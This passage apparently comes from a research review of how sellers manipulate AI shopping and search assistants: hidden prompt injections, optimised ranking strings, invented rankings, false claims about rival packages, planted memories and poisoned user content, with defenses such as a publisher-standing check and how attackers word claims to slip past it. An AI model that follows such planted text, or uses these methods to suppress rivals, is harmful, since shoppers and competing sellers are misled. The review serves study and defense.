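In the main part of the experiment, the researchers tried 23 techniques on two requests per model. Eight of the techniques used instructions, giving 16 trials per model. Haiku 4.5 put the chosen business first in five of these trials and Sonnet 5 in none. Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. It was much more susceptible to false information presented as plain claims or invented rankings, which put the business first in 12 of 30 trials.

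Training can also make a model more resistant to planted instructions. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models against prompt injection, reports that its method substantially reduced the success of strong attacks not seen during training. The trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with openly available weights, still completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks, the same number as the untrained version. In one task, the user wanted to replace a pair of running shoes if their rating was below 4.0. The model read the rating of 3.2, searched the store and bought a better-rated pair within budget. It had learned to resist injected commands without ignoring useful information on a page, but it still relies on the ratings being genuine.

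### Have models outgrown hidden instructions?

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, an article for search marketers, calls the technique a "black hat trick AI outgrew" and claims that models now treat hidden commands as regular words. Most of its support comes from security companies and from Microsoft, Google and Meta describing their own defenses. The author also tested one page with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which ChatGPT and Perplexity both ignored.

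An instruction about cabbages is about the easiest kind to ignore, because it has nothing to do with what the user asked for. An instruction to recommend a certain camera, placed on a page about cameras, fits a shopper's request much better. Nestaas and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that attacks work better when they resemble what the user wants, so a test with cabbages provides little evidence about how well such attacks work.

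The claim has better support than the article gives it, though. Only two of 572 attempts succeeded in that study, even though its 13 models included small, cheap ones. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted instructions even when the attacker could revise them 20 times. A single hidden command to name one product probably fails nearly every time against search assistants running on recent models.

This does not extend to every system. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted injections in the simulated market, but more than two thirds of the attacks on the store's pages succeeded when it was the model behind NanoBrowser. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the 44 hidden instructions from Chen and colleagues, yet instructions succeeded in five of 16 trials when Caville and colleagues let the attacker keep trying. A seller can also keep trying, by revising a page for months. The experiments differ in too many ways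 to isolate the cause, but both comparisons suggest that a model can look safe in one test and fail in another.

The success rates in some of these experiments may be too high for the real web. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) points out that most studies of ranking manipulation give the model the altered content directly. They skip retrieval and text extraction, where a real seller's attempt may fail. The omission matters less on a store's own site, where an agent may open the product page and read its reviews anyway.

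None of these experiments tested a model released since October 2026. The newest assistants may well resist hidden instructions better, given the trend in search. But the larger rankers were often easier to hijack than the smaller ones, so a more capable model may not be more resistant in every role.

### The rival's loss

An attack can hurt a competitor without helping the seller. Most experiments measure only the seller's gain, so they would miss this harm.

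| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Was a rival's loss measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues, two invented cameras | How often Bing recommended each camera | Yes |
| Nestaas and colleagues, real brands | Rates for invented and real cameras | No loss shown |
| Nestaas and colleagues, lab website and news sites | Which sites the assistant cited or left out | Yes, for citations |
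| Yin and colleagues | Which passage won, and how far relevant documents fell | Yes, for documents |
| Wang and colleagues, text attacks | Whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal | Not as lost selections |
| Bansal and colleagues | Payments to the manipulating business | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the model recommended the attacker's choice | No |
| Caville and colleagues | The rank of the attacker's choice | No |

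If a customer's agent buys one meal and pays the manipulating restaurant, another restaurant probably lost that sale. But some agents failed to buy anything, and Qwen3-14B sometimes bought too much, so payments to one business aren't an exact measure of what the others lost. Wang and colleagues recorded every product's share in their small test with Diet Pepsi packs, but that test used altered images and no instruction to leave anything out.

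The gap matters most in the experiment by Caville and colleagues, which tested suppression directly. Two of their techniques told the model not to recommend a named rival that ranked above the chosen business. The chosen business did not reach first place in any of the eight trials, so suppression failed completely by the researchers' measure.

However, removing one rival from a list of five wouldn't normally lift an unlisted business to first place. It would open one place, probably at the bottom, and a different business might take it. In both trials with Haiku 4.5's restaurant list, the chosen restaurant rose from outside the list to fifth. This is consistent with Haiku 4.5 having dropped the named rival, but the published ranks don't show whether it did.

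The other six trials look more like failures. On Haiku 4.5's list of three tour operators, the chosen one started third and never moved up, though removing a competitor above it should have helped. On Sonnet 5, the chosen business never entered the list. Even there, the model could have replaced the named rival with another business, and the rival would have lost its recommendation even though the researchers scored the attack as a failure.

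## Text optimised to lift one product's rank, and what it does to the others

A seller can also use software to choose the words. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have used automatic search to find text that moves a product up an assistant's list. The text need not contain an instruction, or even make sense. All of these methods are promotion, because the search aims to raise one product. Rivals may still rank lower as a result, but the researchers mostly tracked only the product they were promoting.

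### Strategic text sequences

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, wrote records for ten fictional coffee machines, each with a name, description, price, capacity and customer rating. They gave all ten records, along with a request for affordable machines, to Llama 2, a model whose *weights* (the numbers inside it that determine its output) are openly available. They altered one record by adding a *strategic text sequence*, a string that software had built to raise that machine's rank.

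The search starts with a row of filler symbols. An algorithm gradually swaps tokens in this string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the number one and the target machine's name, a likelihood the researchers can calculate for any string. It picks promising swaps using the *gradient*, which estimates how a change at each position would affect that likelihood. Other researchers had developed the algorithm to get models past their safety training. It requires the model's weights, which a seller can download for Llama 2 but not for ChatGPT.

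The score covers only the opening of the answer, so a string scores equally well whether the answer goes on to list all nine other machines after the target or leaves out half of them. The published string looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation to a human reader.

Llama 2 almost never recommended one target machine, which cost $199, to someone who wanted an affordable one. Within 100 rounds of optimising the text string, the machine became the top recommendation. Kumar and Lakkaraju then ran the model 200 times with and without the finished string, and the machine came first in most of the runs that included it.

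Those runs always listed the machines in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the order, the string improved the machine's rank in about 40% of 200 runs, made no difference in about 60%, and lowered it in a few. The search had apparently fitted the string to one exact input. When the researchers also shuffled the machines during the search, the resulting string helped much more often.

The second target, an $89 machine, usually ranked second without added text. Its optimised string also moved it to first place when the products were listed in a fixed order. When the order was shuffled, the string hurt the machine's rank about as often as it helped, until the researchers also shuffled the order while searching for the string. A seller who optimised for one product order could therefore gain nothing if the assistant received another.

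### Readable text

A jumble of symbols on a product page is easy to spot, so later researchers tried to make the text look normal. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) optimised the text to read naturally and avoid words such as "recommend" and "top", as well as to raise the product's rank. They tested four small open models on lists of eight or ten products.

On products from Kumar and Lakkaraju's dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the StealthRank targets an average rank of 1.46, compared with 3.50 for strategic text sequences. StealthRank's text also had far lower *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, at about 76 compared with 2,449. The text was still often broken English. Its effect was also fragile, as changing one token took a coffee machine from first place to not being mentioned.

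*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Rank Anything First, a method that writes text one token at a time. It gives more weight to readability when the model strongly expects a particular next word, and more to rank when the model is unsure. The results are smoother, and some contain factual claims. One text that reached first place added a Pulitzer Prize to the description of an adventure novel. The search had no rule against false statements, so it could select one because it improved the product's rank.

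Xing and colleagues shuffled the products and averaged over ten trials. When a model ranks ten products with no planted text, the average rank is 5.5. Rank Anything First brought the targets to between 2.36 and 5.33, depending on the model and product type. StealthRank did much worse than in its own paper. For coffee machines on Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues had reported an average rank of 1.8, but Xing and colleagues measured 7.34, worse than with no planted text.

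The details of a test can evidently affect the result as much as the method being tested. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, scored a fixed set of StealthRank texts twice, once with StealthRank's own evaluation script and once with a common script that used a different prompt and ten shuffled orders. The *normalized rank gain*, which is 1 when a product moves from last to first and 0 when it doesn't move, fell from 0.25 with StealthRank's script to 0.05 with the common one. The paper did not test which difference between the scripts caused the drop.

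They also compared 15 methods on 729 target products, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main ranker. The methods that used the model's weights gained at most 0.031, or about 0.3 of a place in a list of ten. Ordinary rewriting, such as adding quotations or statistics to the description, gained up to 0.125. A search that repeatedly tried new wording and checked the resulting rank gained the most, 0.179 or about 1.6 places, and moved 24% of the targets to first place.

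The weight-based methods were tested under a prompt they had not been optimized for, so they might do better if the attacker knew the prompt. But sellers usually don't know it, and they don't have the weights of the large commercial models. Text that Xing and colleagues prepared on Llama-3.1-8B averaged rank 5.76 on GPT-5.1. That is no better than the 5.5 they expect without an attack, though they describe it as partially effective. Most sellers would probably benefit more from being able to ask an assistant the same question repeatedly than from having an open model's weights.

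### Commercial models

Two studies from 2026 use this kind of repeated feedback on commercial models. Jin, Zeng and colleagues' *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes CORE, a method that has a language model draft text, adds it to a product's listing, checks the new ranking and revises the draft. In one version the text is an argument for the product, and in another it is a customer review comparing the product with alternatives. A third version uses a meaningless string optimised on an open model.

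The researchers collected real Amazon search results in 15 product categories and always chose the last of ten products to promote. Without added text, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 never put that product in the top five, because they largely kept the order they were given. The most effective kind of text put it first in 80.3% of cases and in the top three in 86.6%. The meaningless strings put it first only about a third of the time in categories such as toys and pet supplies.

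CORE's 80.3% is hard to reconcile with the 24% that Nimase and colleagues measured for their strongest method. They used every product as a target and shuffled the lists, while CORE always started its target in last place. They also warn against comparing gains from different test scripts. Newer models have since replaced all four of CORE's.

SIREN is the method behind the experiments by Caville and colleagues in which an AI model revised one saved web page up to 20 times. Its main advantage is that it replays the same saved pages each time. A live assistant may retrieve different pages whenever someone asks, so a business can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to any planted text.

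The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first stage tested all 23 techniques, and the business reached first place in 40 of 92 trials. The researchers then picked eight techniques that had done well and tried them on two new questions, where they succeeded in 22 of 32 trials. The overall success rate of one half therefore somewhat overstates how well the full set works. Most successes took more than one attempt, with only 12 of the 62 coming on the first.

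To check that these results were not luck, the researchers replayed each successful edit ten times in fresh sessions. The business came first in 80.5% of the replays on average, with 93.6% for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.3% for Sonnet 5, which left the business out of its ranked list in about a quarter of replays. Success against a small model may not predict success against a stronger one. On a question about vegan pizza, edits developed on Haiku 4.5 put the restaurant first on Sonnet 5 only 17.5% of the time, while edits developed on Sonnet 5 always worked on Haiku 4.5.

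Plain claims generally worked better than instructions. To make the comparison fair, Caville and colleagues matched the place where the text went and whether it was encoded:

| Where the planted text was | Mean rank gain, claims | Mean rank gain, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link titles and image descriptions | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link titles and image descriptions, encoded | 0.500 | 0.375 |

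These gains use the best rank from up to 20 attempts, so they are higher than a seller could expect from a single edit. The encoded text never changed the business's rank on Sonnet 5 in either form, but the difference in visible text is large on both models. A made-up "top five" list looks much like the lists on honest travel blogs, and the page alone gives the model few ways to tell them apart.

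### The displaced products

When a model ranks ten products, lifting one pushes the others down on average, because the ranks always add up to 55. In the best result for Rank Anything First, the target's average rank was 2.36, so the other nine must have averaged 5.85 if the model listed all ten. Without planted text they would have averaged 5.5, so each rival lost about a third of a place on average, which few sellers would notice.

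The average does not show that a rival can drop off a short list entirely. If a product jumps from tenth to first and the others keep their order, each of the nine rivals drops one place. A shopper who sees only three products would no longer see the one that had been third. In CORE's tests, the promoted product went from never being in the top three to being there 86.6% of the time. Because a three-product list has a fixed number of places, the rivals together would have lost an average of 0.866 places per list. Jin and colleagues do not report which rivals lost them.

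Promoting a product that was already on the list harms its rivals less. When Kumar and Lakkaraju's $89 machine moved from second to first, no other machine had to leave the answer. The machine it displaced could still be recommended as often as before, though losing the top position could matter a great deal if a shopping agent buys whatever comes first.

In 52 of SIREN's 62 successes, the chosen business began outside the list, so at least one rival must have lost its place each time if the list kept its requested length. In the other ten, the business started third out of three and could reach first without removing anyone. Caville and colleagues' totals do not show which rivals dropped out.

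In one published example, a user asked Sonnet 5 for three wildlife tour operators, and it named A, B and C, all rivals of the operator being promoted. An attacking model then edited link titles and image descriptions on the promoted operator's own website. General praise earned the operator only an honorable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacking model switched to an invented review-site ranking with precise numbers, and Sonnet 5 listed A, the promoted operator and B, in that order, leaving out C. By the ninth attempt, the promoted operator was first, followed by A and B.

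C, which had been at the bottom of the list, disappeared, even though the published sample of the edit did not mention it. A and B, which the sample said the operator surpassed, kept their places. Displacement normally works this way, so the edit would not have helped a seller who wanted to remove A. The model's wording also changed. When it ranked the operator second, it said the operator "markets itself as top-rated", but when it ranked the operator first, it repeated the invented ranking as fact.

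The sample answers from the earlier studies are harder to interpret. Kumar and Lakkaraju print an answer in which Llama 2 recommends the $199 target, a $59 machine and a $349 machine. It omits a $29 French press and the $89 machine that usually ranked second. The $89 machine probably lost its place to the target, but there is no answer generated without the string for comparison. A $349 machine is a strange choice for someone who wants an affordable one. The string may have changed the rest of the list, or Llama 2 may have been bad at this task.

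A rival can also keep its place and still suffer. In one StealthRank example, Llama-3.1-8B listed all ten coffee machines and said it had sorted them by price. The promoted machine came first at $129, although three others were cheaper. The model gave all three the wrong price:

| Coffee machine | Price in the catalog | Price in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrewMaster Classic (promoted) | $129 | $129 |
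| FrenchPress Classic | $29 | $149 |
| QuickBrew Express | $89 | $159 |
| SingleServe Wonder | $59 | $169 |

The planted text called the promoted machine more budget-efficient and didn't mention the others. The model got the prices of the six more expensive machines right, and the three it got wrong were exactly those that would have contradicted the ranking. It may have put the promoted machine first and then produced prices that fitted the order. But Tang and colleagues don't show an answer without the planted text, so the model might have made these mistakes anyway. The French press ranked second out of ten, but a shopper who believed the answer would have thought it cost five times its real price.

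In another example, the small model Mistral-7B put a promoted $899 machine first and listed only nine of the ten products. It left out the Cappuccino King, which at $799 and 4.7 stars was the promoted machine's closest competitor on both price and rating. The planted text did not mention the Cappuccino King, although the omission looks like suppression. The list had no length limit, so displacement doesn't explain the omission. The model could have made a mistake, but one answer isn't enough to tell.

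### Displacement and targeted exclusion

When planted text brings a new product into a list of fixed length, another product must drop out. Experiments could show which product drops out and how often, but the published results seldom include this. They therefore support only a limited conclusion about suppression.

Strategic text sequences, StealthRank and Rank Anything First all search for text that makes the model put the target's name first. An answer that lists the strongest rival second scores as well as one that omits it. To exclude that rival, the search would have to reward answers that never mention it, which requires checking the whole answer instead of only the beginning. None of the three methods was designed to do this, and their success rates are weak evidence of how easy it would be.

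CORE's feedback loop comes closer, because it compares the model's whole ranking with the one the attacker wants, which could in principle put a particular rival last. But Jin and colleagues set out to promote a product, and their success rate measures only where that product ended up.

Besides the two instructions against a named rival covered in the previous section, SIREN included a technique that used text claiming a rival had recurring cancellation problems, without giving the model any instruction. The chosen business ranked first in one of four trials, but the score doesn't show whether the rival dropped in rank in the other three.

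The form of the question can also hide an exclusion. Nimase and colleagues ask the model to rank every product, which is sensible for measuring small changes in position. But a rival that would be left out of a list of three may appear in seventh place in a full ranking. Researchers who want to test for exclusion by lengthening the list would first have to ask for a short one, as shoppers often do.

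At least one benchmark, SafeGEO, measures the quality of the recommendations as well as the target product's promotion. *Humanity's Last Choice* describes the benchmark, which keeps the products' attributes and their usefulness to the shopper fixed. It could show whether promotion makes the list worse for the shopper, but it would not necessarily identify the sellers who lose, since swapping one good camera for another might leave the overall quality unchanged.

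Researchers may be able to measure displacement without new attacks. Nimase and colleagues ran the same ten shuffled lists with and without each planted text, and released their code, prompts and generated texts. Others could rerun the lists and record the change in every product's rank. They would still need new experiments to learn whether text aimed at one strong rival can remove it while the weaker products stay.

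## False statements about a rival

An attacker can use false statements to target one strong rival without giving the model any instructions. If camera A's page falsely states that camera B has been discontinued, a model that treats the claim as true can reasonably recommend A instead. Nestaas and colleagues found in 2024 that wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors could get a model to choose the plugin without any instruction, while ordinary praise for the plugin was not enough. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck and colleagues test a single false sentence about a competing software package. Their agents choose between two packages, so the rival loses a selection each time the attack succeeds.

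### One sentence in a package description

Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. A coding agent can search a registry and pick a package on its own. It sees the publisher's description of each package and a few facts that the registry records, such as the date of the latest release.

In the study's main example, two invented packages do the same job. One has a release fourteen months newer than the other's and 69 times as many weekly downloads. According to a false sentence in the less popular package's description, that package has replaced its competitor, which is now frozen and receives only security fixes. The mention of security fixes gives the agent an innocent explanation for the competitor's recent releases. The agent noted that the less popular package had the older release date and chose it anyway.

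The researchers wrote 24 pairs like this for four registries, which serve Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust programmers. They tested each pair with weak, medium and strong evidence in favor of the honest package, making 72 cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B chose it in 59. In a set of 90 cases without the false sentence, neither model ever chose the wrong package.

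A digital signature can show who published a package, but not whether its claims are true. When the researchers attached a valid signature to the attacker's package, the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases, and half of the replies included the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

The researchers then tried thirteen other models. The false sentence succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, or 50.7%, but the average hides a very wide range. These are seven of the thirteen:

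| Model | Chose the attacker's package | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 72 | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 of 72 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 45 of 72 | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 59 of 72 | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 63 of 72 | 87.5% |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 probably overstates its resistance. It refused to answer nine of its 24 cases, and the researchers counted those refusals as failed attacks. In the 15 cases it did answer, it chose the attacker's package ten times. In a separate test, where the agent had to call an installation tool instead of naming a package, Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. A model can evidently resist this kind of claim, but a large or recent model won't necessarily do so.

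### Claims the agent can check

The attack was much weaker on ordinary products. Louck and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B pairs of Amazon listings, told it to choose by star rating, and planted false claims about the competing product. Claims that disputed what the rating meant changed 4 of 59 choices, and claims about the product's condition or origin changed 2.

Shopping agents are not safe in general, though. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, had already used a single factual claim to move a shopping agent from a cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. The claim was that the cheaper item had been discontinued and that the expensive one was its successor. When the team later ran the same scenarios on GPT-OSS-120B, the claim changed 39 of 75 choices. (In the other 15, the agent already preferred the expensive item.)

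The difference probably arises because the agent can read a star rating on the page, while no field in a listing shows whether a maker has discontinued a product. If so, a false claim about camera B's price would be less dangerous than a false claim about its future. But having the true fact on the page protects only partially. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to pick the package with the more recent release date, the false sentence still misled it in 45 of 72 cases. In one reply, the model quoted both dates correctly and then chose the older package.

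The shopping experiment used AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. Its digital signatures prove that the user authorized the purchase and that nobody altered it afterward, but they don't cover the reasons for choosing the product. The researchers' defense asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorize. This protects the shopper's money, but the cheaper product still loses the sale if the more expensive one is within the shopper's budget.

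A false statement can also remain in an assistant's memory after a purchase. *Hidden in Memory* includes a planted memory that a cryptocurrency exchange misused its customers' funds, which an agent could bring up in a later conversation.

### Why existing checks accept the sentence

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defenses and sorted them into three groups by what each one checks about a piece of text. The false sentence passes all three kinds of check.

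Some defenses check where text came from. CaMeL, for example, labels each piece of information with its source and limits what untrusted sources can affect. But the false sentence comes from the expected source for a package description, the publisher's own account on the registry. A stricter policy against using names from the registry would block every choice, because a user who asks for "a package" hasn't named one and the agent has to get the name from the registry.

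Other defenses measure how much the text influenced the decision. AttriGuard weakens the outside text and checks whether the agent would still do the same thing. This makes sense for an assistant that emails a stranger after reading a web page, but product descriptions are supposed to influence a purchase. An honest note that a camera is waterproof may change the choice as much as a lie does. When Louck and colleagues tested an influence check, it flagged every case, honest or not.

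The remaining defenses check whether the agent's action serves the user's goal. Task Shield looks for instructions in outside text and checks whether each one contributes to what the user wanted. The false sentence contains no instruction, and installing a package is what the user asked for.

### How the standing check works

Nestaas and colleagues had warned that catching this kind of manipulation might require someone to judge whether persuasive text is true. Louck and colleagues avoid that by checking whether the publisher has standing to make the claim. A registry records who published each package, even though it can't be used to verify whether a competitor's developers plan to continue their work.

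Suppose the maker of camera A claims on A's page that its battery lasts ten hours and that rival camera B is no longer made. The check first uses the account that published the page to identify A's maker as the speaker. A language model then reads the description and identifies the subject of each claim. A's maker has standing to make the battery claim because it is about A, but it has standing to make the claim about B only if the platform has designated it to make such claims.

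Let s be the speaker, u the subject and p the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties the platform has designated for claims of that kind. This rule doesn't test whether a claim is true, so it could admit a false claim by A's maker about A's battery and reject a true one about B.

If a claim fails the check, the system deletes the sentence containing it and the agent chooses again. The researchers call this a gate because the system edits only the descriptions that fail. Deletion seems necessary, since just labeling each description with its publisher's name left all 72 attacks working.

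### Results and costs

The check rarely flags honest text. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of real listings (0.9%), five of 353 from the JavaScript registry and one of 292 from Amazon. Three of the five JavaScript flags were real claims about a competitor, such as a package that describes itself as a faster replacement for another. The other two were name-matching errors.

The researchers compared the check with other defenses on the 131 attacks that had succeeded against their two main models and on 348 honest choices by GPT-OSS-120B:

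| Defense | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then delete the flagged sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Standing check, then delete the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Delete every description without checking | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

The strict version of CaMeL stops every attack only because it refuses every request. The standing check does far better here, but the researchers designed both the check and the attacks, so they also tested it on the 90 shopping scenarios from their earlier paper. It flagged 89 of the false claims there. The check adds one model call per decision, which costs about $0.000035 and makes each decision 13% more expensive.

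Deleting the false sentence was less effective on the panel of thirteen models, where 44 of the 426 successful attacks still worked. The researchers had predicted that at most one model would remain vulnerable, but seven did. The planted text did not cause all 44 of these results. With the entire description deleted, the models still chose the attacker's package in 28 of the 426 cases, partly because one small model often misread which of two dates was later.

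An attacker who knows about the check can word a false claim to get past it, but the claim may then have less effect. The researchers gave a language model full details of what the check looks for and had it write 30 templates. Of these, 27 passed every time, mostly by hinting at a claim instead of stating it. The researchers then tested 29 of the templates, which changed only 6 of 348 decisions. Attributing the false claim to an unnamed third party preserved most of its effect but did not get it past the check.

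The check is less reliable for individual publishers than these totals suggest. A second language model flagged about as many honest pairs as the first, but the two agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. The tool that finds the sentence to delete also makes mistakes. When the researchers ran it on honest packages without the gate, the affected publishers kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average, and about half of the deleted passages the researchers inspected were harmless descriptions of the publisher's own package.

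### Gaps in the standing check

The largest gap is that sellers can still lie about themselves. The one attack in the table that still worked relied on a second sentence describing the attacker's own package. Planted criteria, such as the rule about lens mounts, also get through.

The check also has to match names correctly. One of the false alarms occurred because one package's name, "limit", appeared inside another's. Cameras could be even harder to check because a registry records one publisher for each package, while dozens of shops may list the same camera, and a marketplace would have to decide which of them may describe it. The Amazon test shows that the check can run on product listings, but not that a marketplace could make that decision.

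### Honest comparisons, reviews and warnings

A rule that bars sellers from discussing their rivals also removes useful information. If A's battery really lasts twice as long as B's, the check deletes that statement just as it would delete a false one. The shopper can still compare the two cameras if both pages list battery life. But B's maker has little reason to mention that B overheats, so if sellers may describe only their own products, each product's faults will tend to go unmentioned. None of the five flagged JavaScript descriptions affected the agent's choice, which suggests the loss is small in software registries. It could be larger for products that compete mainly through comparisons.

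A detector could instead try to separate fair comparisons from unfair ones. *SCI-Defense* (2026) does this by scoring put-downs of named competitors but not plain factual mentions. This approach could miss a false statement worded as a plain fact.

A strict reading of the rule would hurt independent reviewers even more than competitors. A magazine that tests cameras doesn't make them, so its claims are always about other companies' products, and it has standing only if the platform designates it. Louck and colleagues applied the check to descriptions by publishers, where this problem doesn't arise. Extending it to the whole web would require someone to decide which reviewers are independent, and the paid articles that *GEOHunter* describes are written to look independent. For now, the check makes more sense for sellers' own listings than for everything an assistant reads.

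True safety warnings are the most serious case, because someone could be hurt if one is removed. Louck and colleagues propose designating recognized security teams as sources for software warnings, and acknowledge that a platform that skips this step will suppress legitimate ones. A competitor that finds a fault first would still not be among the designated sources. A platform could seek confirmation from a designated source before deleting a flagged safety claim, though the study didn't test this.

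### True statements about what a product lacks

A seller can also hurt rivals with a listing that never mentions them and is literally true. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) invent a substance and a backstory that makes it sound harmful. The seller states that its product is free from the substance, which is true of every product, and publishes web pages that link the substance to serious illness. An agent that doesn't recognize the name may search for it, find those pages, and favor the only product that promises not to contain it. One of the fabricated texts adds that products without such a promise may contain the substance.

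The researchers gave eight commercial models lists of seven real beauty products, supplements, job postings or vacation rentals. They added the "free from" claim to one item, simulated a search that returned a fabricated research summary, and counted how often the item ranked in the top two. These are the averages across models when the item was in the middle of the list:

| Type of listing | Claim alone | Claim plus fabricated search result |
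|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% |
| Vacation rentals | 41% | 46% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% |

The claim alone had little effect compared with an unaltered listing. The difference for rentals was small enough to be chance, partly because some models misread the invented clause as a protection that the tenant would lose. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable on most types of listing, while GPT-5.4 usually ignored the claim and sometimes ranked the item lower because of it.

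Careful models can be more exposed to this attack. Of each company's models, the stronger one was more likely to search for the unfamiliar name. But the agent in that test had instructions to take whatever steps it needed to reach a safe decision, including about ingredients, so an ordinary shopping request might lead to fewer searches. Davidson and colleagues also simulated the search results and did not plant pages on the live web. Planted pages would probably rank well there, because an invented word has no competing pages.

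When asked directly, seven of the eight models identified the fabricated summary as fake in at least 98% of trials, but the models rarely used this ability when ranking products. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the most suspicious model, mentioned manipulation in no more than 10% of its answers after a search. For one list of seven beauty products, it checked the ingredients and found that no product contained the substance, but still called the promise a "meaningful reassurance".

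Telling agents to distrust unfamiliar names would not be a good fix. The models' ability to tell the invented names from real ingredients and laws that first became public in 2026 ranged from only slightly better than chance to moderately good. An agent that ignored everything new would also ignore a newly discovered hazard.

The standing check would probably miss this attack too, because the listing describes the seller's own product and the web pages describe a substance. Marketplace rules have a similar gap. Davidson and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to review the listing policies of 15 platforms and checked samples of its work. All 15 require sellers to be truthful about their own offerings. Only Amazon, eBay and TikTok Shop also prohibit false or denigrating claims about competitors, and none prohibits text designed to steer an AI agent.

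### Advertising law in the United States

A rival can go to court over some of these statements. In the United States, the main federal law is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. As quoted in *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter* (2019), it covers commercial advertising that misrepresents the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of the advertiser's goods or another person's. Congress expanded the section in 1988 and made clear that it applies to claims about others. A false statement that B's battery overheats fits this description easily, and one that B is out of production probably does too.

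The law protects reviewers more than the standing check alone does. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) lists four requirements for commercial advertising or promotion, including that the speaker competes with the company that sues and wants to influence consumers to buy the speaker's goods. Sierra IP Law's *Lanham Act Unfair Competition* describes a 2017 case in which a doctor sued a blogger over critical posts and lost because the blogger was neither a competitor nor advertising a product. Honest comparisons are also safe in principle, because the law prohibits only false or misleading claims about a rival.

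The law is less clear when only a machine reads the text. Courts generally require that a statement deceive, or be likely to deceive, a substantial part of the advertising audience, according to *Private Remedies for False or Misleading Advertising*. Shoppers are that audience if the assistant repeats the lie about B to them, but they never see the statement if the assistant silently leaves B out. B's maker could point to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2022), which explains that the act also covers messages to intermediaries such as retailers and distributors. An assistant plays a similar role, but distributors are people, who can be deceived, and a court might not extend that coverage to software.

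The "free from" claim is a harder case because it is literally true. But the act also covers misleading statements, and the supporting web pages are plainly false. B's maker would still have to connect the pages to the seller. An instruction to leave B out raises a different problem because it makes no factual claim about B.

### Advertising law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) allows advertisers to compare their products with a competitor's under certain conditions. The comparison must cover goods that meet the same needs, be objective about relevant, verifiable features, and not mislead. It must not discredit or denigrate the competitor. An accurate battery test would normally meet these conditions, but an invented report that B has been discontinued would not. The standing check treats both statements the same way because A has no standing to make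 either.

The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, dealt with text written for machines in *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology NV v Bert Peelaers, Visys NV* (2013). Visys and its competitor BEST both made laser sorting machines. Visys put BEST's name and product names into its website's metatags, which are keywords in the page's code that search engines read but visitors don't see. A Google search for "Best Laser Sorter" then listed Visys second, directly after BEST.

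Visys argued that metatags weren't advertising because they were invisible to users and addressed to a search engine. The Court of Justice called this irrelevant and held that advertising includes indirect forms of representation, particularly when they can influence consumers' economic behavior and so affect a competitor. Hidden text for shopping assistants seems to fit that reasoning well, since it also works by changing what a machine shows a buyer.

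The ruling settles only whether such text can count as advertising. To be misleading under the directive, an advertisement must deceive, or be likely to deceive, the people it addresses or reaches. Silently omitting a rival therefore raises much the same difficulty as in US law, although the court's willingness to include indirect effects may help B's maker. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Advertising, Comparative*, the directive now protects traders, and each member state can choose whether traders enforce it through civil lawsuits or an administrative procedure.

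## Sabotage through text attached to the rival's own product

An assistant researching camera B may read customer reviews, buyers' photos and blog posts, most of which did not come from B's maker. A competitor can plant text there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that read many web pages and write a report. Different questions on the same topic repeatedly led these agents to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. When the researchers added as few as 13 words to one such page, agents retrieved the addition in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. The added words were promotional, but text attacking a rival could presumably reach an assistant the same way.

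### Reviews that stop a purchase

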